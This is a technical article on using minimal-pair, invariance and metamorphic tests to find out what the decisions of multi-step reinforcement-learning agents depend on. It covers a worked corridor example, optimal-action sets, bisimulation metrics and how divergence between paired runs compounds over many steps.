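# Minimal-pair and invariance tests for agents that act over many steps

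## Why an agent's score does not show what its decisions rest on

A minimal-pair test for an agent changes one feature of the agent's situation, keeps everything else the same, and compares what the agent does with and without the change. An invariance test is the same procedure with a feature that should make no difference. Researchers use both to find out what an agent's decisions depend on, for example whether a driving system brakes for pedestrians or for the zebra crossing where they usually stand. The ideas come from linguistics and software engineering. They are harder to apply to agents than to programs that answer a single question, because each action changes what the agent faces next.

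Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is everything outside it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the standard formalism, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, which includes everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent receives an *observation*, which may leave out part of the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the case where the observation reveals the whole state as a simplification. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, by which it picks its next action from what it has seen. After the agent acts,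 the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*.

A *run*, also called a "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode", is one complete sequence of states, observations and actions. The *return* is the total reward in a run, and an agent's score is usually its average return over many runs.

### A corridor, a key and a door

In an invented example, an agent stands in a corridor one cell wide, with a key two cells to its left and a door three cells to its right. The agent moves one cell at a time and picks up the key by stepping onto it. If the door is locked, the agent needs the key to pass through. Passing through the door ends the run and gives the only reward, which is 1. The shortest plan takes 7 moves if the door is locked (two left to the key, then five right) and 3 moves to the right if it is open.

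One policy, the door-reader, looks at the door and fetches the key only if the door is locked. Another, the key-fetcher, always fetches the key, whether or not the door is locked. With a locked door, both take 7 moves and collect a return of 1. With an open door, the door-reader takes 3 moves and the key-fetcher takes 7, but both again collect 1. Both therefore average exactly 1 over any mixture of locked and open doors.

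This is partly by design. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. The chapter also sets an exercise similar to the corridor, in which a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, and the student must explain why it doesn't improve. Every escape earns the same reward, however long the robot wandered first.

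The obvious fix is to penalize slowness, either by subtracting 1 for every step or by *discounting* later rewards, so that a reward on move $k$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, passing the door on move 3 is worth 0.81 and passing it on move 7 is worth 0.53, so the two policies score differently when the door is open. But suppose that 19 of every 20 test corridors have locked doors. The door-reader then averages 0.545 and the key-fetcher 0.531. A gap that small could have many causes, and the averages don't show that the door is the cause. If every test corridor has a locked door, the two policies score the same.

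Large systems have the same problem, since a return covers only the states that the agent visits. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played exceptionally well. It may still choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, as long as those positions never come up in games against experts.

A more direct approach is to take one corridor with a locked door, copy it, and unlock the door in the copy. A deliberate change like this to one feature of a state, observation, instruction or environment rule is an *edit*, and two situations that are identical except for one edit are a *minimal pair*. Unlocking the door is a *relevant edit*, because the correct behaviour is different afterwards. The door-reader goes from 7 moves to 3, while the key-fetcher stays at 7, and a single pair has shown what the average return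 did not. Repainting the corridor wall is an *irrelevant edit*: the correct behaviour stays the same, and neither policy should react. (Formal tests of relevance exist, but here inspection is enough.)

Repainting may look like a wasted test. It isn't, because of a third kind of policy. Suppose that in all the training corridors the walls happen to be grey where the door is locked and white where it is open. A wall-reader, which fetches the key whenever the wall is grey, then makes exactly the same moves as the door-reader in every one of those corridors. No reward scheme can separate the two there, discounted or otherwise. Edits can:

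| Policy | Locked door, grey wall | Door unlocked, wall still grey | Door still locked, wall now white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-reader | 7 moves | 3 moves | 7 moves |
| Key-fetcher | 7 moves | 7 moves | 7 moves |
| Wall-reader | 7 moves | 7 moves | never gets through |

Unlocking the door gives the same result for the key-fetcher and the wall-reader, and repainting gives the same result for the key-fetcher and the door-reader, so both tests are needed to tell all three policies apart. Experimenters have since edited real training environments in much the same way.

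The example assumes that the agent can see the lock from where it stands. If the lock is visible only from the cell next to the door, the agent's first observation omits part of the state, and the verdict on the key-fetcher changes. Checking the door first then takes 3 moves if it is open and 11 if it is locked (two right, four back to the key, five to the door). Fetching the key first always takes 7. When more than half of all doors are locked, always fetching the key is faster on average, and the agent is not at fault for failing to react to a lock it cannot see.

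### Pairs in linguistics and language-model testing

Phonologists have long used minimal pairs such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in one sound and mean different things. This is evidence that p and b are separate sounds of English. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to strings of words. It used 67 generated sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and counted a pair as correct if the model assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some of the sentences are strange, which could affect the result if each were tested alone, but both members of a pair are equally strange, so any difference in probability comes from the grammar.

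The results also show that an average can hide large differences between grammatical rules. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs overall, but in 99.6% of those testing the agreement of words like "themselves" with their antecedents and 70.6% of those testing which parts of a sentence a question word can come from. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that the method is still common, and reviews evidence that asking a model outright whether a sentence is grammatical can understate its competence, since the answer also depends on how well the model follows instructions.

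In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) address a problem much like the 19 locked doors in 20. Test sets have systematic gaps that let simple rules score well. In one collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears where one sentence follows from the other, so a model can gain accuracy by answering "does not follow" whenever it sees "cat". Gardner and colleagues asked experts to edit existing test items slightly so that the right answer changed. One item pairs a photograph with the true statement that two chow dogs are face to face, and changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes the statement false. A model gets credit for *contrast consistency* only if it answers the original item and all its edited versions correctly. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals,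 by up to 25%.

Contrast sets consist mostly of relevant edits. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also covers irrelevant ones. Its testing method, CheckList, includes *invariance tests*, where the prediction should stay the same, and *directional expectation tests*, where it should move in a known direction or at least not in the opposite one. Swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a model judges the tweet positive, but a commercial Google model failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame." should not make the judgement more positive, but the same model failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases. Two other models recognised duplicate questions with about 91% accuracy but changed their answers in 18.2% and 12.0% of cases when a typo swapped two neighbouring letters.

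CheckList's invariance and directional tests are also practical because the tester doesn't need to know whether the original tweet was positive, only how the model's answers to the original and edited tweets should compare.

### Relations in place of right answers

Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed that idea from software engineering, where it addresses the long-standing "test oracle problem". An *oracle* is whatever decides whether a program passed a test, such as a list of correct answers, a formal specification or a human judge. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the problem is acute for language models because the expected output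 may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Agents are no easier to judge, because although anyone can count the moves in the corridor, few people could name the correct action for a robot halfway through a long task in a cluttered kitchen.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around this problem. Testers usually pay no further attention to a test that reveals no error. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that the program was still faulty despite its plausible answer, and built new inputs from the old one to expose the fault. A full-return run in the corridor is a test that reveals no error.

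One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, the answer is hard to check. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from $a$ to $c$ must equal the shortest distance from $c$ to $a$, even if the program returns a different path because two paths tie. They planted a one-line error in such a program, and it reported a plausible distance of 34 from $c$ to $a$ by way of $d$ and $b$. They exposed the error without knowing the true distance by also running the program from $a$ to $c$, from $c$ to $b$, and from $b$ to $a$.

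The general form is a *metamorphic relation*: if the inputs stand in relation $R_i$, the outputs must stand in relation $R_o$. For a program $P$ and any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$R_i(x, y) \Rightarrow R_o(P(x), P(y)).$$

In the network example, $R_i$ holds when $x$ and $y$ are the same two-way network with start and goal swapped, and $R_o$ holds when the two distances are equal. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, use this formula to test reinforcement-learning policies. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, state it for two or more inputs, so their version also covers the check on separate legs.

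The implication can show that a program is wrong, but not that it is right. If $R_i$ holds and $R_o$ fails, the program is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, but the relation alone doesn't show which. If $R_o$ also holds, the program may still be wrong on both. For example, a path-finder that answered 34 to every question would always pass the swap test. Contrast sets have the same limit. Gardner and colleagues say theirs can show that a model is out of line with the task, but cannot confirm that it is in line.

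How many faults a relation catches also depends on how strict it is. Gross and colleagues warn that many relations are easy to write down but reveal few faults, because they concern trivial properties or allow too much. In the corridor, for example, a good policy certainly satisfies "Unlocking the door must not increase the number of moves", but so does the key-fetcher, which takes 7 moves whether the door is locked or unlocked. "Unlocking the door must reduce the number of moves" catches the key-fetcher, but it holds only in layouts where the key lies off the direct route, so the tester has to know something about the layout before using it.

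### Where agents differ from classifiers

Most of these methods were developed for programs that take one input and return one output, such as a classifier that sorts tweets into positive and negative. An agent's actions, however, change its later inputs. When the door is unlocked, the door-reader first steps right instead of left. By the second step, the two runs differ in the agent's position as well as in the lock, so comparing the second actions no longer isolates the effect of the lock, and the differences may grow in later steps. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, observed that most work on verifying neural networks covered single calls and did not consider sequences of decisions.

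Several actions may also be equally right. If the corridor is widened to two rows, with the agent in the upper row and the key and the door in the lower one, the agent must step down once on its way to the key. It can do so before, between or after its two steps to the left, and all three routes lead to the door in 8 moves. If repainting the wall makes the agent switch routes, the agent has made no mistake, but a tester who demanded identical actions would record a failure. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, avoids this by comparing end states. Two task descriptions form a pair if they should produce the same booked meeting, whatever steps the agent takes. However, a tester who checks only whether the agent got through the door will also pass the key-fetching agent in the unlocked corridor, even though its detour was unnecessary.

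## Choosing a change and stating what it should do

In the corridor, it is obvious that the lock matters and the paint does not. This is harder to see in a larger environment, and a tester who gets it wrong will fail a sound agent or pass a faulty one. The tester should therefore work out, before any run, which actions are best in the original situation and in the edited one.

### Comparing the best actions

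Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the *optimal action value*: the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. The optimal actions in $s$ are the ones with the highest value,

$$A^*(s) = \{a : Q^*(s,a) = \max_b Q^*(s,b)\}.$$

$A^*(s)$ is a set because actions can tie. Suppose an edit turns $s$ into $s'$. The edit is irrelevant at $s$ if $A^*(s') = A^*(s)$. It is *strongly relevant* if the two sets have no action in common, because an agent that takes the same action in both states must then be wrong in at least one. If the sets differ but overlap, the tester can't judge the agent by whether its action changed.

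With the discount of 0.9 used earlier, the values for the first move in the corridor are:

| Situation | $Q^*$ of left | $Q^*$ of right | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: door locked, key two cells to the left | 0.531 | 0.430 | left |
| Door unlocked | 0.656 | 0.810 | right |
| Wall repainted | 0.531 | 0.430 | left |
| Key moved to the cell on the agent's right, door locked | 0.656 | 0.810 | right |
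| Key moved to the same cell, door unlocked | 0.656 | 0.810 | right |

Unlocking the door is strongly relevant in the original layout, and repainting changes no value. Moving the key is also strongly relevant, but it makes the lock stop mattering. The agent picks up the key by walking over it, so three moves to the right are best whether the door is locked or open. If a tester unlocked the door in the new layout and the agent didn't react, the tester would learn nothing about whether the agent looks at locks.

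Suppose instead that picking up the key takes a separate action. The agent should still move right first in both cases. It is then standing on the key, and its second action should be to pick up the key if the door is locked and to walk on if the door is open. The lock now affects what the agent should do, but only from the second step on.

Delayed relevance of this kind is common. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) studies it in a well-known environment where a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger and drives to the passenger's destination. The destination does not affect the best move until the passenger is in the taxi. After that, it matters everywhere except in four cells at the bottom of the grid, where going north is always a best move. If a tester changes the destination at the start and checks only the next action, an agent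 that never reads the destination will pass.

The best first moves can overlap between the two versions, as they do in the two-row corridor, where the agent starts in the upper row and the key and door are in the lower one. The best first move is either left or down when the door is locked, and either right or down when it is open. An agent can therefore be right in both versions by moving down each time or by switching from left to right.

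Jong and Stone would call the lock *policy irrelevant* at that first step. Their condition is that at least one action is optimal whatever value the feature takes:

$$\bigcap_{s'} A^*(s') \neq \emptyset,$$

where $s'$ runs over all states that differ from $s$ only in that feature. This tells a tester whether an agent may ignore the feature. Whether an agent must react to it is a different matter, and for a single pair that requires sets with nothing in common.

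When a feature has more than two values, comparing them in pairs can miss that the feature matters. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, use the same intersection to check whether a list of facts about a situation is enough to determine the next action, and they require checking all the states in a group together. Suppose three values of a feature give the optimal sets $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. Every pair overlaps, so no pair is strongly relevant. But no action is right in all three states, so an agent that ignores the feature must choose a wrong action in at least one of them.

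All this assumes that the tester knows $Q^*$. Estimates are less reliable, especially where actions tie. Jong and Stone give an example in which one training run produced values that made an irrelevant feature look necessary, because small errors had broken a tie in different directions. They repeated the training 25 times and applied a statistical test to the estimates, rejecting irrelevance only if the same difference recurred consistently.

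### Showing that an edit is irrelevant without solving the task

Computing $Q^*$ exactly means solving the task the agent is supposed to solve. But a tester can identify some irrelevant edits without computing it, because the structure of the environment makes them irrelevant. Researchers have described several kinds of structure that do this in *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), the standard formal model of an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

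The strictest reason is *bisimulation*. Sort the states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same class satisfy, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

$$r_s^a = r_{s'}^a \quad\text{and}\quad P_s^a(C) = P_{s'}^a(C),$$

where $r_s^a$ is the immediate reward and $P_s^a(C)$ is the probability of landing somewhere in $C$. In the corridor, put each state with a grey wall in a class with its white-walled twin. Every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same next class, so the twins are bisimilar. The argument also covers every later step, because the next states are twins as well. An equality of optimal actions at one state gives no such guarantee, as the taxi's destination shows.

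Exact equality is a demanding requirement. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe two states that reach a rewarding state with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If $p$ and $q$ differ at all, the two states are not bisimilar, however small the reward. Such probabilities usually come from measurement, so a rounding error could make an irrelevant edit look relevant. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, object more generally that exact groupings don't help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike.

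Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. With natural weights, it satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \left[(1-\gamma)\,|r_s^a - r_{s'}^a| + \gamma\, T_d(P_s^a, P_{s'}^a)\right].$$

$T_d$ is the minimum total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other, with each move weighted by the amount of probability moved. The definition is circular, so the computation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

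The tester can sometimes expect the same best action in $s$ and $s'$ even when the distance between them is not zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action's optimal value can differ between $s$ and $s'$ by more than $d(s,s')/(1-\gamma)$. An action whose optimal value in $s$ exceeds that of every other action by more than twice that amount is therefore still the best one in $s'$.

Bisimulation compares like-named actions, so it cannot handle a mirror image. If the key is two cells to the right and the door three cells to the left, the best first move changes from left to right, and the edit looks strongly relevant. But nothing has changed except that left and right have swapped. Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, deal with this by mapping actions as well as states. A *homomorphism* from one decision process to another consists of a map $f$ on states and, for each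 state $s$, a map $g_s$ on its actions, such that

$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), f(s')) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'')=f(s')} P(s,a,s''), \qquad R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a).$$

In other words, translating a state and action and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then translating. Ravindran and Barto's example is a square grid with the goal in one corner. Going east from a cell on one side of the diagonal is equivalent to going north from its mirror image on the other side. Actions that correspond in this way have the same optimal value, so the tester can widen the definition of an irrelevant edit to include edits for which $A^*(s') = g(A^*(s))$, where $g$ is a relabelling known in advance.

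The conditions for a homomorphism are strict. Ravindran and Barto describe a building with five similar rooms, each containing an object to collect. No homomorphism simplifies the whole task, even though collecting an object and leaving is much the same in every room. They therefore apply the conditions only to what happens inside a room. A tester can likewise claim symmetry for only part of a run.

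Bisimulation is the finest of five levels in a hierarchy by Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize what states in the same group have in common at each level:

- the same rewards and transition probabilities (bisimulation)
- the same value for every action under every policy
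- the same value for every action under optimal play
- the same best action, with the same value
- the same best action only

The level determines what the tester may compare. If the key in the locked corridor is moved one cell further left, the best first move is still left, but the shortest plan takes 9 moves instead of 7 and its value drops from 0.531 to 0.430. The tester can expect the same first action but should not expect the same return. If a wall is added directly to the agent's left in the open corridor, a move left leaves the agent where it is. Going right is still best and still worth 0.81, but the value of a mistaken move left rises from 0.656 to 0.729, so a bad agent's score may improve while a good agent's should stay the same.

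At the coarsest level, states count as identical whenever they share a best action. Jong and Stone show that an agent which treats states this way may learn the wrong policy. In their example, two states have the same best action but one is worth more, and an agent that treats them as identical chooses the route with the larger immediate reward, even though it leads to the less valuable state. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) therefore also tracks how much worse each wrong action is than the best one. The problem matters less for testing, and a tester who judges only the next action can ignore it.

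Checking any of these conditions by brute force takes a lot of computation. Ferns and colleagues report that finding bisimilar states takes on the order of $|A||S|^3$ operations, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, and that computing their bisimulation distance takes on the order of $|A||S|^4\log|S|$, times a factor for the desired precision. The taxi environment has 500 states. Adding one feature with ten possible values raises that to 5,000 and multiplies $|S|^4$ by 10,000. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Pérez (2026) computes the distance faster by recasting it as a worst-case planning problem, but that method also needs a list of the states and their transition probabilities.

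Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding symmetries is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Shleyfman and Jonsson, in *Computational Complexity of Computing Symmetries in Finite-Domain Planning*, proved a similar result for planning tasks and used it to explain why programs find such symmetries surprisingly easily in practice.

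A tester usually has a specific edit in mind and can take a shortcut. Ravindran and Barto describe a procedure that lists the features on which the reward depends, then repeatedly adds the features that influence those already listed until there are no more to add. The tester can ignore any feature not on the list, and the work grows only polynomially with the number of features. In the corridor, the reward depends on getting through the door, which depends on the agent's position, the lock and the key. Wall colour influences none of these, so it stays off the list. The procedure is conservative and keeps the lock on the list even when the key lies on the way to the door and the lock therefore makes no difference.

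### What the agent should do after the edit

Once the tester knows how the best actions compare, they can set one of four expectations for the agent. The simplest is that it takes the same action, as after repainting. This applies only when there is a single best action. If several actions tie for best, the tester should check only that the new action is still in $A^*$.

If the tester mirrors an image, the expected action should be mirrored too, so left becomes right. Similarly, if the tester shuffles a numbered list of options, a language model should choose the same option under its new number. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten *decision models*, which are fast models that choose among supplied options, and found that sensitivity to order was widespread. The effect grew with the number of options, and Liu and colleagues warn that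 it can compound over several decisions.

Sometimes the tester knows only the direction in which behaviour should shift. Gross and colleagues give the example of an agent landing a spaceship, which should use more thrust if gravity increases. The tester doesn't need to know the right amount. Their agent can fire the main engine, fire one of two side thrusters or do nothing, so no single action means "more thrust", and the tester has to count engine firings over the whole landing. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) likewise expresses knowledge about a task as relations between states and actions, without assuming that any particular action is correct. The tester can also find the direction by comparing difficulty, since unlocking a door never makes the corridor harder.

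After a strongly relevant edit, the tester should expect a different action. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) gives good examples of both this and an irrelevant edit. A simulated office agent may change a calendar entry only if it has authority for that project and the calendar is available. Otherwise it should hand the task to someone else. Its notes have room for either the date or a link, so it must decide which will be useful. In 64 families of cases, the experiment separately varied the assignment of authority, the project, the person's listed job title and the calendar's availability. Changing the title while authority stayed the same left the date as the preferred note in every pair, as it should.

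### Checks before the run

An edit with a clear expected outcome can still make a bad test, most often because it changes more than one thing. If wall colour still follows the lock, as it did in the training corridors, a tester who asks for the same corridor with an open door also gets a white wall, and the wall-reading agent passes. With language models, the extra change is often length. In an experiment in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), removing the other questions from a prompt stopped a model's answers from flipping, but it also made the prompt shorter, so the other questions may not have been the cause. Two simultaneous changes can also have the same correct outcome. The office agent should hand over its task both when it lacks permission and when the calendar is down, so if an edit introduces both problems, a handover doesn't show which one the agent responded to.

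The opposite mistake is to change too little. Jong and Stone point out that if an environment records an important feature twice, either copy can be ignored as long as the other remains, but both can't be ignored together. If a door has both a lock icon and a red light, switching off only the light makes the two signals contradict each other. The tester has to change everything that carries the same information.

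The task must also still be solvable. If the tester removes the key and leaves the door locked, both moves are worth zero, so both are optimal and the tester can't learn anything from a change in the agent's behaviour. Similarly, beyond a certain gravity, no amount of thrust will land the spaceship safely.

The edited state should be one that the rules of the environment allow. Suppose the tester puts a key in the agent's hand but forgets to remove the one on the floor. The best move is now to the right, but an agent that heads for any key it sees goes left, so it seems to ignore what it is holding. In a real corridor, the key disappears from the floor when the agent picks it up, so heading for any visible key never causes this mistake. The tester can still use states that the agent could reach but has never visited. For example, it is fair to test TD-Gammon on legal backgammon positions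 that never come up in games against experts, though a tester may care less about failures there.

An edit must also change what the agent observes. Changing a lock doesn't do this if the lock is visible only from the next cell and the agent is farther away. A change to gravity may also be hidden, since, as Gross and colleagues note, an environment's physics can be part of its state without being part of what the agent observes. The spaceship can still respond once its speed readings show that it is falling faster, so the test has to allow it some time. Li, Krishnan and Padman avoid the problem by computing the correct actions only from what the agent has already seen. If it hasn't yet seen an object it needs, the correct actions are those that reveal unexplored places. In an invariance test, an invisible edit makes passing too easy. If the tester repaints a wall behind the camera, a policy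 that always gives the same response to the same input cannot fail, because its input hasn't changed.

Finally, the goal must stay the same. Repainting the wall is irrelevant if the instruction is "go through the door", but not if it is "go through the door in the grey wall". *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* distinguishes reordering the options in a question, which preserves the problem, from adding an option or new evidence, which can change it. If a model changes its answer because a better option was added, that is not an error.

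### Relevant to whose goal?

One objection is that $Q^*$ depends on a reward function that someone chose. Suppose the corridor's reward is 1 for getting through the door, with no discount and no time limit. Both first moves are then worth exactly 1, because an agent that sets off in the wrong direction can always turn round, so $A^*$ contains both moves whether the door is locked or open. By the definition above, the lock is irrelevant. The key-fetcher makes no mistake under this reward, and fails the test only because the tester wants it to be quick.

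This is correct, and a tester should accept it. A verdict is always relative to a specification, which the tester has to state. In Gross and colleagues' account of metamorphic relations, a violation shows only that a policy is incorrect with respect to its specification. If the designer doesn't care about speed, the key-fetcher is fine.

The objection applies only to the verdict. The key-fetcher makes the same seven moves with and without a lock, whatever reward function we use to judge it. That may be worth knowing even if nobody minds the detour now, because someone may want a faster agent later.

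A tester can also change the goal on purpose. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* includes a refund task in which the costs of different outcomes change while the notes, the customer's eligibility and the agent's permissions stay fixed. Only one of the note-keeping methods compared changed its selection, in 243 of 400 pairs. It ranks notes by the consequences of the actions they support. Across both sets of costs, its losses were 23.7% lower than those of another method, four-factor retention. Under one of the two sets, however, its loss was slightly higher (827 against 799), even though it had responded to the changed goal.

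## Running the pair: how one change grows over many steps

Once the tester has chosen an edit and worked out what effect it should have, the agent acts in both versions of the situation and the tester compares the two runs. In the corridor, a run takes only a few moves, so the tester can easily see where and why the two runs diverge. But many real tasks take hundreds of steps, and one different action can lead the agent to states that never come up in the other run. The *divergence step* is the first step at which the agent takes different actions in the two runs. After that step, differences between the runs no longer isolate the effect of the edit.

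### How often runs diverge, and what it can cost

Take an edit that should make no difference, and suppose that as long as the two runs still match, the agent has a probability $e$ of acting differently at the next step. The runs then match through the first step with probability $1-e$, through the second with probability $(1-e)^2$, and through $T$ steps with probability

$$(1-e)^T.$$

For $e = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, the probability of a perfect match is 0.36, so an agent that ignores the edit in 98% of its decisions still produces a different run almost two times out of three. Over 200 steps, the probability drops to 0.018. For nine out of ten pairs to stay identical for 50 steps, $e$ would have to be about 0.002. In practice, $e$ varies from step to step, since an agent that is sensitive to wall colour may react only when it faces a wall. The probability of a perfect match is then the product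 of the factors $1-e_t$.

A divergence may have a large or small effect, depending on whether the agent returns to the original path. If it returns immediately after each different action, the two runs differ in an average of $Te = 1$ of the 50 steps. If the runs never agree again after they first diverge, they differ in an average of about 19 steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed the same kind of growth in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the agent disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the agent's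 expected total cost over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the agent can go wrong at each of $T$ steps, so the probability of at least one disagreement is at most $T\epsilon$. The other arises because a disagreement may put the agent in a state that the expert never visited. Its training gave it no guidance there, so it may incur the full cost of 1 on each of up to $T$ remaining steps. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the extra cost.

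Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using each prediction as input to the next. If the program errs 2% of the time when given the correct previous item, it averages one mistake in 50 predictions. When it works from its own predictions, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 14.6 mistakes in 50.

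The theorem also applies to some paired tests. Repainting the corridor changes neither its rewards nor its transitions, so an agent in the repainted corridor behaves like a second policy in the original corridor that sees grey walls as white. The agent's behaviour before the repainting corresponds to the expert in the theorem, and its behaviour afterwards corresponds to the learner. If repainting would change the agent's choice in a fraction $e$ of the states on its original runs, its expected total cost can rise by at most $T^2e$. With $e = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, this bound is 50, which is already the maximum total cost over 50 steps. The bound is informative only when $e$ is smaller than $1/T$.

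The theorem also treats the expert as the standard, but neither run in a pair is a standard for the other. Even if the agent does better after the repainting, the change is still a sign that it reacts to paint. The theorem does not cover an edit such as unlocking the door, which changes the transitions themselves and should make the runs diverge.

The bound improves in environments where mistakes are easy to undo. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

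$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the rate of disagreement in the states that the agent itself visits. In a long corridor, a step in the wrong direction costs two moves, the step itself and the step back. With $u = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 2 extra moves instead of 50. If the corridor had a pit that the agent could not climb out of, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth would return.

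Even in a forgiving environment, an agent needs to know what to do once it has strayed. This is why Ross and colleagues measure $\epsilon$ in the states the agent itself reaches, and why their training method, DAgger, repeatedly runs the agent, labels the states it reaches with the expert's actions, and retrains the agent on them. Reinforcement-learning agents also train on states their own actions lead to, so they may recover better than pure imitators. But an edit can take them to states that were rare in training, and a tester who measures $e$ only along the original run will miss what they do there.

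### Small gaps in continuous control

So far, we have treated two actions as either the same or different. But an agent controlling a robot arm or a car selects actions from a continuous range, so its two runs usually differ slightly from the first step. The test should therefore measure whether that difference grows.

The standard tool is *Lipschitz continuity*. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, a framework for metamorphic testing of reinforcement-learning agents, assume that the environment has this property. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two runs' states at step $t$. If the environment has constant $L_p$ with respect to state and action together, then

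$$d_{t+1} \le L_p\left(d_t + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert\right),$$

where $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two actions. If the policy has constant $L_\pi$, the actions differ by at most $L_\pi d_t$. Substituting this gives

$$d_{t+1} \le L_p(1+L_\pi)\,d_t, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d_T \le \left[L_p(1+L_\pi)\right]^T d_0.$$

With a growth factor of 1.1 per step, a gap can become about 117 times as large in 50 steps, so a one-millimetre gap can become nearly 12 centimetres. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about half a percent of its original size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls a function with a Lipschitz constant below 1 a *contraction*.

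Discounted returns may stay close even while the states move apart. If the difference in reward at each step is at most proportional to $d_t$, the discounted differences have a finite sum whenever the growth factor times $\gamma$ is below 1. With a growth factor of 1.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the product is 0.99, and the sum is at most 100 times the largest possible reward difference at the first step.

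These are upper limits, and they can be very loose because the constants measure the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a car's next distance from the centre of its lane is its current distance plus its steering action, and its policy always steers back by half the current distance. Here $L_p = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, so the formula allows a growth factor of 1.5 per step, or about 640 million over 50 steps. But the gap between two such cars halves at every step, because each steers halfway back to the centre.

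With discrete actions, the derivation fails at the policy. Suppose a controller balances a pole on a cart and can only push left or right, with a boundary between the angles where it pushes left and those where it pushes right. Away from the boundary, a small difference in angle doesn't change the action, but two poles on either side of it get opposite pushes however close their angles are, so no finite $L_\pi$ exists. Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore define the property differently for discrete actions and compare next states only when both runs take the same action. The gap between the runs grows by a factor of at most $L_p$ per step while the actions agree, but it can jump by an amount unrelated to its previous size when the actions differ.

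To find out whether gaps grow in practice, Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the *maximal Lyapunov exponent* of trained policies. This is the average logarithmic growth rate of a gap that starts out extremely small. With $d_t$ as above, it is

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\ln d_t - \ln d_0}{t},$$

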